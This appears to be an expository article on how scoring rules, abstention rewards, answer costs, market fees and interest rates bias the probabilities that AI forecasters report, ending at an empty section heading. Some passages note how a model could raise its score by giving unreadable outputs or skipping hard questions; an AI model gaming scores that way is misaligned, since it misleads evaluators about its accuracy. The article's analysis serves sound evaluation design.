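# How participation costs and abstention options bias the probabilities that AI forecasters report

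## How AI forecasters are trained and scored

An AI forecaster is a language model that reads a question about a future event and states a probability for it, sometimes after using search tools to gather evidence. The question may concern an election, a ceasefire or an interest-rate decision, and it comes with a resolution rule that fixes the date and source for determining the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), defines the task as stating the probability that the question resolves "yes", using only information available before a decision time. Once the question resolves, a formula turns the stated probability and the outcome into a score. Developers rank forecasters by their average scores. They also use the score of each answer as a reward in training, which changes how the model answers later questions.

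Other terms in the reward, such as a penalty for computation, a reward for abstaining, or extra weight on some outcomes, can also change the probabilities a forecaster reports. Small probabilities are the most susceptible, because a forecaster can report 0% when the correct probability is 1% on dozens of questions before one of the events happens and reveals the error.

The best AI forecasters now perform about as well as skilled people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between bots and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's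 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable on that benchmark from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, also objects in *Not So Fast* that sports databases and climate records can settle some of the questions the benchmark counts as tests of judgment.

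### One question through training

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on events. One question in the study was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times in a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron.

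For each training question of this kind, the researchers draw a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, collect news headlines from before that date, and put the question and the headlines into the prompt. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. The researchers already know the outcome, so they can compute the reward immediately. The reward is minus the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. A report of 3% on the Ukraine question receives −0.0009 if Trump falls short of twenty mentions and −0.94 if he reaches them. An output without a readable probability receives −1, the same as complete certainty in the wrong outcome. The researchers present the questions in chronological order and use each one only once, because a second pass would teach the model the outcomes themselves.

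This training works only if the model has no information from after the cutoff date. If a later article is in the prompt, or the model's original training text already contained the outcome, training rewards the model for recalling the outcome rather than predicting it. Xu and colleagues call the first failure feature leakage and the second parametric leakage.

Other developers use the same basic method but vary who does the research. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?". Mantic ran its research agents beforehand and stored what they found, so training adjusted only how the model turned evidence into a probability. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment built on live questions, also trains the model's own search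 queries. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a single model that searches, reads articles and reports a probability at several dates before the same event resolves. A penalty for searching can change what a model looks up only if training also adjusts its searches.

Developers usually turn rewards into changes in the model through group-relative training, most often with an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model produces several independent answers to one question, four in Turtel and colleagues' GRPO runs and eight in Mantic's. The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's mean score, and makes the text of above-average answers more likely and that of below-average answers less likely. Suppose four answers to the Ukraine question end in 0%, 3%, 5% and 20%. If the event does not happen, the 0% answer scores 0.011 above the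 mean and the 20% answer 0.029 below it. If the event does happen, the 20% answer scores 0.23 above the mean and the 0% answer 0.13 below it. Each rare "yes" outcome therefore changes the model more than each common "no" outcome, and over many similar questions these changes balance when the reported probability matches the event's frequency. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. Some versions, including standard GRPO, also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes the updates more equal in size. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that this division makes forecasts overconfident.

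### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. Lower is better, so its negative is used as the reward. The main alternative is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes.

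A forecaster's "belief" here means the probability best supported by the information it has gathered. This is an ideal to compare the reported probability against, and a language model does not necessarily contain such a number.

Take a forecaster whose belief is 20%, and three reports it might make:

| Report | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
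|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.170 | −0.545 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.160 | −0.500 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.200 | −0.592 |

Shading the report down to 10% saves 0.03 in the four cases out of five where nothing happens, and costs an extra 0.17 in the fifth. The savings come to 0.024 on average and the loss to 0.034. In general, with belief p and report r, the expected Brier score is

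p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when r = p. This depends on squaring the distance between report and outcome. If the penalty were the plain distance, it would average 0.2(1 − r) + 0.8r in the same example, and the best report would be 0%. A model trained on that score would learn to report 0% for every event it considered less than 50% likely.

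The Brier and log scores, both proper, differ most for probabilities near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster reports 0% for something that then happens, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the log score. Mantic found that training with the Brier score was more stable, perhaps because its range is bounded. Developers who use the log score often set a minimum on the probability that enters the logarithm, but the score is then no longer proper for beliefs below that minimum. Ye and colleagues, who use a minimum of 0.001, show that a forecaster whose belief is lower than this gets a better expected score by reporting zero, because the penalty if the event happens is the same and the score if it doesn't is slightly higher.

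### The expected score of a truthful report

Write G(p) for the expected score, counted as a reward, of a forecaster that has belief p and reports it. For the Brier reward the formula above gives

G(p) = −p(1 − p).

This is −0.25 at a belief of 50%, −0.16 at 20%, −0.0099 at 1%, and 0 at certainty, so its graph against p is U-shaped with a minimum at 50%. The equivalent function for the log score, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is also U-shaped. G matters when a forecaster may abstain, because G(p) is the expected score of an honest answer before any other payment or cost, and it is lowest on the most uncertain questions.

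Every proper score produces such a convex curve, one that never bends downward. A fixed report, say 40%, earns one score if the event happens and another if it does not, so its expected score is a straight-line function of the belief. Each possible report has its own line. Under a proper score the truthful report is the best one at every belief, so G is the upper edge of all the lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upward. The line for a 40% report touches G at a belief of 40% and lies below it everywhere else. At a belief of 20% it lies 0.04 below, which is the expected score lost through that misreport in the table.

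Convexity also gives information a value. Suppose a forecaster's belief is 20%, and one more search is equally likely to move it to 0% or 40%. Answering now has an expected reward of −0.16. After the search, the expected reward is 0 if the belief moves to 0% and −0.24 if it moves to 40%, which averages −0.12. The search therefore adds 0.04, and a reward that deducts more than 0.04 for searching favours answering without it.

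### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about a fifth of the events it gives a 20% chance happen. Evaluators commonly summarize calibration with expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. On Turtel and colleagues' 1,265 test questions, the untrained model had an error of 0.089 and the best-calibrated trained model had an error of 0.054.

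Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by stating the base rate on every question, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Proper scores reward both calibration and the ability to make that distinction. Mantic uses a rescaled log score on which answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Stating 18.8% on every question, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, scores 22.3, while Mantic's trained model scores 45.8.

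Expected calibration error also barely increases when forecasts of rare events are wrong. Suppose a tenth of all forecasts assign a probability of 0.01% to events that happen 1% of the time. Those probabilities are too low by a factor of a hundred, but they add only about 0.001 to the expected calibration error.

### The probability of an event and the probability of being right

Some AI forecasters answer open-ended questions, which come with no list of outcomes to assign probabilities to. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated about 52,000 such questions from news articles. One was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. Their model gives a name and the probability q that the name is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the name is correct and −q² if it is wrong. If the name's true chance of being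 right is c, the expected score is highest when q = c, where it equals c². The model therefore does best by choosing the most likely name and reporting its true probability.

That q is confidence in an answer, which people easily confuse with the probability of the event on yes/no questions. A forecaster that gives an event a 1% chance is 99% sure of "no", and one that gives it 0.01% is 99.99% sure. Suppose a rule permits an answer only when the forecaster is at least 90% sure of being correct. The rule excludes every forecast between 10% and 90% but allows both of these, and it would still allow them if the threshold were 95% or 98%. Abstention based on correctness therefore does not affect the choice between 1% and 0.01%, although for an insurer facing a possible loss of a billion dollars, the expected loss is $10 million at 1% and $100,000 at 0.01%.

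### Four faults

A costly or optional answer can spoil a forecast in four ways, and each calls for a different repair.

A model's report may differ from its belief, defined here as the probability that its evidence supports. For example, the model may state 0% when the evidence it has gathered supports 3%. Any reward that is maximized by reporting something other than the belief can cause such a misreport, and a floored log score can do so at very low probabilities. Under this definition, a model that misreads its evidence also misreports its belief.

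A forecaster may skip the questions on which it would do badly. Readers who see only its answers will then overrate it, even if every probability it reports is honest and well calibrated. How much this affects its ranking depends on how the benchmark fills in missing forecasts.

The belief may rest on too little information, because a model that stops searching early can report exactly what its few articles support and still be far from what a fuller search would have shown. A score on the final forecast alone cannot separate this information gap from the reporting gap, so Ye and colleagues measured the effect of training on each. They froze the sets of articles found by their trained model and by the untrained one, then gave both sets to several models that could not search. Each of these models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles. When the trained and untrained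 models used the same articles, the trained model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from reporting. (Their Brier score sums over all the options, so on a yes/no question it is twice the one used above.)

Finally, even with a proper reward, a complete question set and adequate evidence, training may fail to produce the probabilities that optimize the score, because the algorithm distorts the reward when it updates the weights. Turtel and colleagues saw this with standard GRPO. On the Ukraine question, their model's output described twenty mentions as extremely unlikely and the probability as almost zero, then gave 0.000 as the answer. Under the Brier score, zero is the best forecast only if the event cannot happen.

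## Fixed costs of answering, and costs that depend on the answer

Suppose a forecaster loses a fixed amount c whenever it answers, such as a flat charge per submitted forecast, and receives a fixed reward a whenever it abstains. If the score is strictly proper, these amounts affect which questions the forecaster answers but not the probabilities it reports.

To see why, write S(r, p) for the expected score of report r at belief p. An answer is worth S(r, p) − c. The same c comes off every possible report, so the ranking of the reports stays as it was and the belief p remains the best one. An honest answer is therefore worth G(p) − c, where G(p) is again the expected score of a truthful report, and the forecaster answers when

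G(p) − c ≥ a.

If such a forecaster reports 3%, its belief is 3%. The cancellation also holds in group-relative training. A charge of c on each of four answers lowers each answer's reward and the group's mean by c, so each reward stays the same distance from the mean. The proof covers only costs that arise after the forecaster has formed its belief, because a charge for each search can change how much it searches and therefore what it believes.

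### Silent regions

Under the Brier reward, G(p) = −p(1 − p), so the forecaster stays silent when p(1 − p) exceeds −(a + c). The silent beliefs lie between

½ − √(¼ + a + c) and ½ + √(¼ + a + c).

If the quantity under the root is zero or negative, the forecaster loses nothing by answering every question.

| Reward for silence (a) | Cost of answering (c) | Beliefs that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
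| −1 | 0 | none |
| −0.25 | 0 | none |
| −0.25 | 0.01 | 40% to 60% |
| −0.16 | 0 | 20% to 80% |
| −0.0475 | 0 | 5% to 95% |
| 0 | 0 | everything except certainty |

Silence can be the better choice even when its reward is negative. A reward of −0.16 for silence is better than the −0.25 earned by an honest answer of 50%. If the reward for silence is −0.25, silence only ties with an honest answer of 50% and is worse than every other honest answer.

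G is convex for every proper score, so the beliefs at which it falls below a + c form a single interval. Under the log score, a silence reward of −0.500 removes the same beliefs, from 20% to 80%. Raising a fixed silence reward therefore removes uncertain forecasts first and small probabilities last. To remove a belief of 1% under the Brier reward, a developer would have to set the silence reward above −0.0099.

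### The price of an unreadable output

Language models sometimes fail to output a probability, so every developer has to choose a reward for that failure, even if they never meant to let the model abstain. Turtel and colleagues give an unreadable output a reward of −1 in training, and *FutureWorld* uses the same figure. That is 0.75 less than the reward for answering 50%, the least informative honest answer. The penalty encourages the model to give a probability for every question, without favouring any particular probability.

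Turtel and colleagues assign a loss of only 0.25 to an unreadable output when they evaluate the finished model, because a guess of 50% would receive the same loss. An honest forecaster still gains nothing by failing to answer, but an overconfident one can. If it reports 0% for events that happen 30% of the time, its loss averages 0.30 per question, so its score would improve if those outputs were unreadable.

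A developer can also leave invalid outputs unscored. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) tests how models that read images interpret stock-price charts, and it logs invalid outputs but does not convert them into probabilities. A model that gives invalid outputs on the hardest charts then gets a better average than one that attempts them. In training, the corresponding mistake would be to give invalid outputs a reward of zero. Zero is the highest possible Brier reward, so gibberish would get the same reward as a perfect forecast.

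When training divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, the −1 penalty also shrinks the reward differences between readable answers. In the previous section's Ukraine example, the four answers were 0%, 3%, 5% and 20%. If the event does not happen, the rewards for 0% and 3% differ by 0.0009, which becomes 0.053 after the division. If an unreadable output replaces the 20% answer, the −1 raises the group's standard deviation from 0.017 to 0.43, and the difference after division is only 0.002. The update then mostly teaches the model to produce a readable number and teaches it almost nothing about which small number to choose. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the difference stays at 0.0009 in both groups.

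A model can also give a readable probability after unreadable reasoning. Turtel and colleagues found that one of their models switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, so they added penalties for stray foreign text, nonsense and missing explanations, and a possible bonus for a good explanation. These terms depend on the text around the probability, so they don't change which probability is best to report. They would if the grader gave higher marks to explanations that sounded certain, because the bonus would then depend on the reported probability.

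### Gains over a baseline

Many platforms score a forecast by how much it improves on a baseline m. The baseline may be 50%, a market price or, as in Metaculus's peer scores, the performance of other forecasters. A forecaster that abstains scores zero, the same as if it had reported m.

The expected gain from an honest answer is G(p) minus the expected score of reporting m. In the picture from the previous section, this is the gap at p between the curve G and the straight line for the report m. Under the Brier score the gap is

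(p − m)².

Under the log score it is

p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the belief from the baseline, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Both expressions are zero when p = m and positive everywhere else.

Some prediction markets pay forecasters this gain directly. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes market scoring rules, under which each new forecaster pays the score of the previous forecast and receives the score of its own. If taking part is free, any disagreement with the current forecast is worth reporting, but if it has a fixed cost c, a disagreement is worth reporting only when the forecaster expects to gain more than c by doing so.

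| Belief | Baseline | Expected Brier gain | Expected log gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0039 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

The first disagreement, the one in the tail, matters more to an insurer because it doubles the expected loss, while the second raises it by about a fifth. But reporting the first earns only a hundredth as much as reporting the second under the Brier score, and about a fifth as much under the log score. As the cost of answering rises, the forecaster stops reporting the first disagreement before the second under either score, and does so far sooner under Brier.

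The Brier and log scores use different units, so a fair comparison needs costs that have the same effect near 50%. With a baseline of 50%, a cost of 0.0005 under the Brier score or 0.001 nats under the log score makes a forecaster abstain when its belief is between about 47.8% and 52.2%. With a baseline of 1%, the log forecaster abstains between about 0.6% and 1.5%, while the Brier forecaster abstains from 0% to 3.2%. The Brier forecaster abstains even when it is certain the event will not happen, because correcting a baseline of m downwards gains at most m², which here is 0.0001, less than the cost.

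So the baseline reverses the earlier pattern, in which small probabilities were the last to disappear. The published forecast would stay at 1% while forecasters privately believed the probability was 0.1% or 3%, even though those who did answer would still be honest.

Wang used a baseline to measure the opposite error, answering with nothing to add. One part of the benchmark scores each chart twice, once as preceding a rise and once as preceding a fall. The best report is 50%, which scores the same as abstaining. Any other report adds a loss equal to the square of its distance from 50% under the Brier score, and at least twice that under the log score. Reports from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, differed from 50% by 22 percentage points on average, which implies an extra Brier loss of at least about 0.05 per question that the model would have avoided by abstaining.

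### Fees that grow with the report

The fixed-cost result fails as soon as the charge depends on the number reported. Suppose a forecaster pays a fee of k for each unit of distance between its report r and a reference value m. Under the Brier score its expected reward is

−p(1 − p) − (r − p)² − k|r − m|.

The best report is the forecaster's belief moved towards m by k/2, or exactly m if the belief is within k/2 of m. Moving the report slightly from the belief towards m barely raises the squared error, because a square is flat at its minimum, but it lowers the fee in proportion to the move. Further moves add squared error at an increasing rate, until at a distance of k/2 from the belief a further step would add as much error as it saves in fees. The forecaster stops there, or at m if it reaches m first.

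Let k = 0.02 and m = 2%. A forecaster with a belief of 0.5% reports 1.5%. The fee for the honest report would have been 0.0003. At 1.5% the fee is 0.0001 and the added squared error is another 0.0001, so the misreport saves only 0.0001 but triples the stated risk. Every belief between 1% and 3% produces a report of 2%, and even a forecaster certain that the event cannot happen reports 1%. At a belief of 30%, the same fee moves the report only to 29%.

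A reader who knows k and m can undo the shift to recover the belief, unless the report equals m. In that case, the reader can tell only that the belief lies in the band.

Such a fee distorts small probabilities less under the log score than under the Brier score, because the log score's penalty curve is much steeper near zero. The shift is about k·r(1 − r), which shrinks as the probability approaches zero. With k raised to 0.04, a report of 50% moves by the same one percentage point as in the Brier example, but a belief of 0.5% becomes a report of only 0.52%.

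Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty of this general kind, for moving away from the answers of a reference model. If the reference model usually answers 2%, learning to answer 0.5% incurs a penalty. Turtel and colleagues use a small penalty in their GRPO runs and repeatedly reset the reference to the current model, so the penalty limits how much the model changes at each step of training without tying the final model to the original model's answers.

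### Fees in prediction markets

Both kinds of cost affect prices in prediction markets, and AI forecasters use these prices as evidence and as baselines. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens, and a "No" share pays $1 if it does not. When "Yes" costs q, "No" costs about 1 − q. A trader who believes q is too high buys "No", which pushes q down.

A flat fee stops some of these traders from trading. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) explains that a constant transaction fee makes trading not worthwhile for anyone whose belief is within a certain distance of the current price. Turtel and colleagues added a fee of one cent per share when they tested their forecasts in a simulation of Polymarket. With that fee, if "Yes" trades at 1%, a "No" share costs 99 cents plus one, so a trader who is certain the event won't happen makes nothing by buying it. A trader who believes the event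 has a 0.5% chance of happening expects to profit from buying "No" only when "Yes" trades above 1.5%.

The real fee on Polymarket has a different shape. Under the rules in force until 20 November 2026, Polymarket charged the trader who accepted an existing offer

number of shares × rate × p(1 − p),

where p was the share price. The rate was 0.04 for politics and zero for geopolitics. On 100 political shares this came to $1.00 at a price of 50 cents and 4 cents at a price of one cent. With that fee, a trader who believes an event has a 0.5% chance can profitably buy "No" whenever "Yes" costs more than about 0.52%. A fee that vanishes towards 0 and 1 does little to protect wrong prices there.

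Field data on fees are mixed. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) compares what buyers of unlikely outcomes on Polymarket paid with what they received, before fees. When each market counts equally, these buyers lost 13.0% in markets flagged as charging a fee and 5.2% in the others, which means long shots were more overpriced in the markets with fees. Pooling all purchases, which gives heavily traded markets more weight, reverses the result. Buyers then gained 10% with fees and lost 21% without, though both confidence intervals include zero. The flag does not show how much each trader paid in fees, and markets with fees cover different subjects from those without. The equal-weighted gap fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that fees caused the mispricing.

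### Money locked up until resolution

Interest can matter far more than fees on questions that take a long time to resolve. Suppose an event has a 0.5% chance of happening within a year, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "No" share returns 99.5 cents on average at the end of the year. To match 4% interest, it must cost no more than 99.5/1.04 = 95.7 cents today, so "Yes" must trade at 4.3% or higher. Below that price, a trader who knows the true probability has no reason to bet against the event.

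That trader has no reason to buy "Yes" at 4.3% either, since the share is worth about half a cent. The price therefore reaches 4.3% only if someone else buys, perhaps because they enjoy the bet or misjudge the odds. Interest only deters the traders who would have pushed the price back down, so the price can stay wherever such buyers left it between about 0.5% and 4.3%.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) accordingly treats the price as a discounted expected payoff, and estimates the discount from contracts that had not yet paid out but whose outcomes were nearly certain. Older evidence is consistent with such a discount. Page and Clemen (2013), cited in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets. They found that prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before resolution but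 significantly biased for more distant events.

Polymarket ran an almost pure example in 2025, when traders placed about $3.3 million on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Bloomberg Law's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that betting against it earned 5.5% a year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will Jesus Christ Return in an Election Year?*, proposes that some "Yes" buyers were betting that other traders would need cash. It cites as a precedent a contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky in the 2024 US election, which it gives a 0.1% chance. The price of "Yes" rose from 0.3% in late October to about 1.5% on election day, when holders of "No" sold their shares to free money for other bets. A buyer who never believed Harris would win Kentucky could have sold for about five times the purchase price.

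Readers of the same post offered rival explanations, including sincere believers, people buying as a joke, the risk that Polymarket would resolve the question wrongly, and payments to traders who post offers on both sides of a market. For the 2026 version of the contract, Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* describes a second market on whether the odds of Christ's return would pass 5%, which gave its traders a reason to move the price in the first. Interest explains why such a price can persist, but we can't tell from these cases how much of the price is due to interest.

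An obvious fix is to pay interest on the locked money, and several markets now do. Kalshi, a US exchange, pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to US users with an average balance of at least $250. ForecastEx contracts, available through Interactive Brokers, pay 3.13%. Polymarket was paying 4.00% in March 2026, but only on 13 long-running events, such as the 2028 US presidential election. Its stated aim was to keep long-term prices accurate. All three rates can change.

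| Where the money is held | Interest on the position | Lowest "Yes" price at which betting against a one-year, 0.5% event matches 4% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A market without interest | 0% | 4.3% |
| Interactive Brokers (ForecastEx) | 3.13% | 1.4% |
| Kalshi | 3.50% | 1.0% |
| Polymarket, listed events | 4.00% | 0.5% |

The last column ignores trading fees and assumes the position keeps roughly its original value. These markets pay interest on a position's current value, so a trader whose $500 of shares falls to $250 earns interest on $250. This makes little difference for a "No" share bought at 98 cents unless the event becomes much more likely.

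One of the post's readers suggested another fix, letting the "Yes" and "No" shares together cost less than a dollar. At 4% interest, if an event had a 0.5% chance and the market resolved in a year, "Yes" would trade at about 0.48 cents and "No" at about 95.7 cents, and the ratio of the two prices would give the correct odds.

An AI forecaster should correct a market price of 4% on a distant event for interest before using it as evidence. *FutureWorld* allows its models to find market prices while they search, but its questions resolve the next day, so interest has little effect on those prices. On a question that resolves in a year, a model that copies a price of 4% for an event with a 0.5% chance overstates the risk eightfold. If the benchmark also uses that price as its baseline, a model can improve on the baseline's expected Brier score by about 0.0012 just by correcting for interest,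 12 times the improvement from correctly moving a 1% baseline to 2%.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

A forecaster may also gain or lose from what other people do with its report. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor chooses the hall when the forecast chance of rain is at least 80%, and the forecaster values that choice at 0.1 on the Brier scale. If the forecaster believes the chance is 50%, reporting 80% lowers its expected score by 0.09 but gains it 0.1, so it exaggerates. It does the same for any belief between about 48% and 80%.

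Boutilier proves that the mayor can restore honesty by paying a proper score minus the forecaster's private gain from the decision that the report leads to. The payment and the private gain then add up to an ordinary proper score with its own convex curve G. If the mayor doesn't know the private gain exactly, some incentive to misreport remains. With the Brier score, an uncertainty of δ in each private value allows the report to be off by up to √(2δ), so δ = 0.0002 can move a forecast by two percentage points.

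Honesty does not guarantee that the forecaster takes part. Boutilier defines two conditions:

- Weak participation: at every belief, the expected payment for a truthful report is at least zero. This holds when G(p) is at least the private gain from the decision that the truthful report leads to.
- Strong participation: at every belief, the forecaster's total expected benefit from a truthful report is at least what it would get from any decision the mayor might take without a forecast. This holds when G(p) is at least the private gain from the forecaster's favourite decision.

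If the mayor in the example adds a constant K to the Brier score, then G(p) = K − p(1 − p). Weak participation requires K = 0.26, because at a belief of 80% p(1 − p) is 0.16 and the mayor deducts another 0.1 for the hall. With this K, the total benefit of answering at a belief of 50% is only 0.01. A forecaster who expects the mayor to choose the hall when there is no forecast will stay silent at that belief, since silence is worth 0.1. Strong participation requires K = 0.35, which raises the benefit of answering at 50% to 0.1.

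The rule for when to answer is the same as for fixed costs, except that the value of not answering now depends on what happens without a forecast. A developer who measures only the score can miss this and assign not answering a value of zero, which is wrong if the model's reward also includes the result of an action that its forecast may prevent.

### Risk aversion

These results all assume a forecaster that maximizes its expected score. People who are paid for their forecasts often prefer a smaller certain payment to a risky one with a higher average, so a score that is proper for a risk-neutral forecaster can make them misreport. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid 100 times one minus the Brier score. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds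 and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst would rather report 50% than 75%.

This shading towards 50% inflates small probabilities. Liu and Saona model risk aversion with the utility function −e^(−θz), where z is the payment and a larger θ means more caution. If the payment is one minus the Brier score, setting the derivative to zero gives the best report r:

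r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] · e^(θ(1 − 2r)).

With θ = 1, the forecaster would accept a guaranteed 0.38 in place of a coin toss between 0 and 1. It would then report 68% when it believes 75%, and 2.5% when it believes 1%. For beliefs near zero, caution multiplies the odds by almost e^θ.

The fixed-cost result holds under this utility function. A report's certain equivalent is the sure payment that the forecaster would accept in its place. Subtracting the same amount from every payment lowers each report's certain equivalent by that amount, so the best report does not change. Among strictly risk-averse forecasters who maximize expected utility, only those with exponential utility have this property in general. A fixed cost can make the others more or less cautious, and so change the probability they report.

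If the designer knows the forecaster's utility function, it can choose payments whose utilities form a proper score. Otherwise, it can pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, with a higher score giving a higher chance. Even a risk-averse forecaster wants that chance to be as high as possible. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that this still assumes the forecaster values the prize equally whether or not the event happens. That assumption can fail for rare disasters. For example, someone who believes bankruptcy has a 1% chance, and who would value the prize twice as much after it, does best by reporting about 2%.

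Developers who train a model on its average reward avoid this problem, because averaging is risk neutral. They can reintroduce it by transforming the score before averaging. For instance, replacing the score z with −e^(−θz) would teach a model to report 2.5% for events that happen 1% of the time.

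## Which questions get answered, and how benchmarks fill the gaps

A forecaster that reports its belief on every question it answers can still mislead readers, because the questions it answers may differ from the ones it skips. For example, a forecaster might face 1,000 questions with a baseline of 1%, and believe the probability is 0.5% on 900 of them and 5.5% on the other 100. The participation cost is 0.001 per answer, in Brier units. The expected gain from an honest answer is the squared distance between belief and baseline, which is 0.000025 at a belief of 0.5% and 0.002025 at 5.5%. The gain exceeds the cost only at 5.5%, so the forecaster answers those 100 questions and skips the other 900.

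The forecaster's published forecasts for those 100 events average 5.5%. If its beliefs are right, five or six of the events will happen, so the forecasts are well calibrated. But its average belief over all 1,000 questions is only 1.0%, so a reader who treats the published forecasts as typical of the full set will expect 55 events when about 10 will happen.

A benchmark that needs a complete set of forecasts has to put something in the gaps.

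| Treatment of the 900 skipped questions | Average probability | Events expected in 1,000 questions | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5.5% | 55 | 0.0520 |
| Filled with 50% | 45.6% | 456 | 0.2302 |
| Filled with the 1% baseline | 1.45% | 14.5 | 0.00970 |
| Filled with the forecaster's beliefs | 1.0% | 10 | 0.00968 |

Filling unanswered questions with 50% heavily penalizes forecasters for skipping them, but the filled values are useless as probabilities. Filling with the baseline barely changes the Brier score, yet it overstates the number of events by 45% because each filled value is half a percentage point too high. The Brier score squares each error, which makes it negligible, but 900 errors in the same direction add up when the probabilities are summed.

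The bias can also be downward. If the baseline were 5% and the cost stayed the same, the forecaster would answer the 900 questions where it disagrees with the baseline by 4.5 percentage points and skip the 100 where it disagrees by half a point. Its published forecasts would then average 0.5%, half the true figure.

### Visible and hidden reasons for silence

The harm from such gaps depends on whether a later user can see what caused them. Suppose forecasters are asked whether each of 1,000 companies will go bankrupt within a year, and an insurer uses the published forecasts to estimate the risk for similar companies. The insurer knows only each company's industry.

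Suppose first that the 100 companies are all mines and that the forecaster's beliefs depend only on the industry. The published 5.5% is then right for mines, and the insurer can see that it has no forecasts for other industries. If the forecaster had answered a few of the other 900 questions, those answers would have averaged 0.5%, and weighting the two groups by their true sizes would have given 1.0%. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", meaning that among questions that look the same to the user, the answered and skipped ones have the same risk. There may be few answers, but collecting more of them improves the estimate.

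Now suppose the 100 companies are spread evenly over all industries, and the forecaster chose them because its searches found reports of unpaid bills. The insurer finds an average forecast of 5.5% in every industry, although the true average in each is 1.0%. Asking ten times as many questions would produce ten times as many answers, still averaging 5.5%. These data are "missing not at random", and collecting more in the same way would only make the insurer more confident in the wrong number.

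Developers can reveal some hidden reasons for skipping by publishing what the forecaster found on every question, including those it skipped. This is easier for AI forecasters that search than for people, because the AI's searches leave a log. If the decision to skip depends on something the log doesn't record, the developer needs the forecaster to answer some randomly chosen questions (covered later).

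### Which questions people choose

The questions that human forecasters choose to answer are evidence of their skill. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) added data on these choices to a statistical model that estimates people's ability from the probabilities they report. Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, and adding the choices improved the model's ability estimates.

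Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, applied a method from educational testing to data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran for several years. The method estimates people's ability along with the difficulty of each question. Ability estimates from the first three years predicted both accuracy and activity in the fourth year better than the forecasters' average Brier scores did.

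For a crowd forecast, this pattern is mildly reassuring, since the people who don't answer a question are more often the weaker forecasters. But it concerns how many questions people answer, and a forecaster who answers many may still avoid the hard ones. It is also weak evidence about AI forecasters, because people who answer more questions may be more interested or better informed, whereas a language model's coverage depends on its reward, its instructions and whether its software runs without errors.

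### Average scores and the crowd's forecast

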